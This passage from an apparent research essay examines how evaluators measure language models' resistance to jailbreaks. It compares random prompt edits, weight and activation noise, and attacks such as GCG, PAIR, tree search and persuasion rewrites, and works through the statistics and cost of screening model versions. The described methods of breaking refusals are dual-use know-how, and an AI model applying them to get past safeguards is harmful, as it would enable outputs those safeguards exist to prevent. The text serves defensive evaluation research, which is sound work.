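VISAGE correctly ranks Vicuna last, but it puts Llama 3 ahead of Llama 2, even though Llama 2 resisted GCG better. Plain requests rank the models in the same order as GCG, though the two Llamas differ by only one request in 520. Three models are far too few to choose between the measures, but the results suggest that evaluators should use weight noise, like random edits, only if it predicts jailbreak vulnerability better than plain requests do.

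Peng and colleagues proposed the VISAGE score for a different purpose, to predict how easily fine-tuning would remove a model's refusals. Their evidence is a single comparison between Llama 2 and Vicuna, which has the lower score. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85% of harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89%. After 100 examples, the figures were 95% and 97%.

The researchers also tested stored jailbreak prompts on models with slight noise added to their weights. The prompts succeeded less often, much as they do when their characters are edited. The test for Llama 2 included only four prompts that worked on the original model. A developer could add noise to the weights before each reply as a defence, but the researchers point out that attackers could look for prompts that work on many altered copies.

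Changes to a model's weights, like changes to an image's pixels, are far more harmful in a few directions than in the rest. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random changes to the weights with changes of the same length in the worst direction they could find. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights kept their abilities under moderate random changes, but even a very small change in the worst direction destroyed their refusals, mathematics and coding.

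The researchers connected the two with the formula from randomised smoothing. If a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in its weights behaves safely with average probability p, then after any change of length t to the weights, that average is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).

For Qwen 2.5 7B, p is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003, so the formula guarantees that the average stays above one half for any change shorter than 0.0038. The noise has a typical length of about 250, because it affects some 7 billion weights at once. The model therefore tolerates random changes about 65,000 times as long as the longest change the guarantee covers.

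A change to the embedding weights can have the same effect as a change to the prompt, so Chen and colleagues also derived a bound for altered prompts. They describe it as a heuristic, and it covers swaps between tokens with nearly identical embeddings, such as a word with and without a space before it. It does not cover random capitalisation, which can split a word into different tokens, so it would not rule out even the attack that Hughes and colleagues used.

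Later studies have mostly applied the basin idea to fine-tuning. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals disappeared quickly when the weights moved at right angles to the difference between the safety-trained and untrained versions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares methods for keeping a fine-tuned model safe using VISAGE, which measures how well refusals survive random weight changes. The paper's own method scored highest at 56.1, but VISAGE doesn't measure whether refusals survive a jailbreak.

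Noise in activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, can break refusals too. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that pushing activations in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues track how the probability of a model's original reply changes as its activations change. This can reveal gradual weakening that a count of broken refusals would miss. We don't yet know whether either measure ranks models by their resistance to optimised prompts.

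### How evaluators test current models

Evaluators mainly test the leading models by attacking them. At the UK AI Security Institute, Davies measures a model's resistance partly by how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues' leaderboard combines random and expert-guided search. Some developers also pay bounties to outsiders who find jailbreaks, which exposes a model to many attackers' ideas.

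*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares attacks that need very different amounts of effort. In the simplest version of a persuasion attack, the tester sends one persuasive rewrite of the request and ignores the reply. The adaptive tree search, TAP, develops several rewrites at once. The table gives the share of attempts that at least four of five judges ruled harmful.

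| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Persuasion, one try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The persuasion attack ranks the three models in the same order as the search, but it exaggerates the differences between them. It succeeds 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while the search succeeds only 1.7 times as often. On Fable 5, the search succeeds 12 times as often as the persuasion attack, so testing with persuasion alone would make that model look much safer than it is. An easy test can therefore mislead an evaluator about the level of risk even when it uses real attacks.

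Neither this study nor the leaderboard includes a noise test. The study's other two methods are fixed templates and repeated refinement of a prompt, and the leaderboard's random search combines techniques that attackers already use.

### What a flag and a pass imply

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, produced by different training runs, system prompts and compression settings. Using invented rates, say an attack with a fixed budget would jailbreak 20 of them, and a noise test flags 60% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 80.

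| Result of the noise test | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Share vulnerable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged (20 versions) | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Passed (80 versions) | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| All 100 versions | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A flag raises the chance that a version is vulnerable from 20% to 60%. That is a good reason to attack the version soon, although 8 of the 20 flags are false alarms. A pass lowers the chance only to 10%. To lower it to 1% with the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch about 96% of vulnerable versions.

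Repeating the test may not help much, because some versions may be vulnerable only to prompts that random edits almost never produce. Those versions would pass every time. If the first run's misses were instead due to chance, a second run would catch 60% of the remaining eight.

The meaning of a pass also depends on how common vulnerability is. If 95 of the 100 versions were vulnerable, the same test would pass about 42 or 43 versions, and 38 of those would be vulnerable. A rate this high may be more realistic when the attacker is determined, since the UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. An evaluator therefore needs to define "vulnerable" with a limit on the attacker's effort, such as a jailbreak within one hour of expert work. Otherwise nearly every version counts as vulnerable, and a screen can't usefully separate them.

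### Is screening worthwhile?

The main argument for screening with random edits is that it takes less compute than running attacks. Beyer and colleagues put GCG at 256,000 forward passes per request, and PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, at up to 60,000. If each reply has 500 tokens, testing 25 random edits takes 12,500 forward passes. PAIR therefore takes up to about five times as many, and GCG about 20 times as many.

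In the example, screening all 100 versions and then running PAIR on the 20 flagged ones takes as much compute as running PAIR on 40 versions. If PAIR succeeds on every vulnerable version, this plan finds 12 of them, while attacking 40 versions at random would find eight on average. With GCG, the same plan takes as much compute as attacking 25 versions, which would find five on average if they were chosen at random.

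These savings assume that the noise test catches 60% of vulnerable versions, but nobody has measured that rate for real versions. Plain requests may screen just as well, and they need one reply each instead of 25. Evaluators could start with plain requests and a small sample of known jailbreaks, then add random edits only if the edits reveal something the other tests miss.

A noise test is also easier to repeat than an attack, whose result depends on the attacker's skill and on small details of the set-up. But a repeatable result applies only to the conditions of the test. Park and colleagues' experiments suggest testing with the system prompts that a developer will deploy, because a test without one could give the same falsely reassuring result every time.

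Repeatable tests are especially useful for catching changes that make a model less safe. Such changes are common and often look harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* warns that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* found that shortcuts for running a model faster can also weaken its safety. Running a full attack after each such change would be impractical for most developers.

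Random edits have already caught one such regression, when 4-bit compression damaged Llama 3 in a way that plain requests hardly revealed. But they will miss a regression that affects only optimised prompts. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a set of jailbreaks that worked on earlier versions and trying them on each new version, alongside the noise test. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the developer will need to refresh the set after a new pretraining run.

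The most serious danger is false assurance. A manager under deadline pressure may read "passed" as "safe", although one in ten of the passed versions in the example is vulnerable. Evaluators can reduce this risk by attacking every version before release and using the screen only to decide the order. For versions that stay in internal use, they can attack a random sample of those that passed. A sample of ten from the 80 that passed would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the eight vulnerable versions. Over several rounds, evaluators could also use these samples to estimate how many vulnerable versions the screen misses, which they can't learn from noise testing alone.

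Developers may also tune their models to the test. Suppose they retrain the 20 flagged versions until all pass, and the retraining stops failures under noise without making any version harder to attack. All 100 versions now pass but 20 are still vulnerable, so passing no longer helps identify the vulnerable ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that a similar focus on benchmark scores held back research on image classifiers for a decade. Researchers published many defences with impressive scores, and later evaluations broke most of them, often with attacks that already existed.

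Developers can also tune a model to an attack, as R2D2's developers did with GCG. Evaluators can make tuning harder by changing the random edits for each release and by applying the same edits to harmless prompts to catch blanket refusals. They also need to attack some retrained versions with methods the developer did not use in training.
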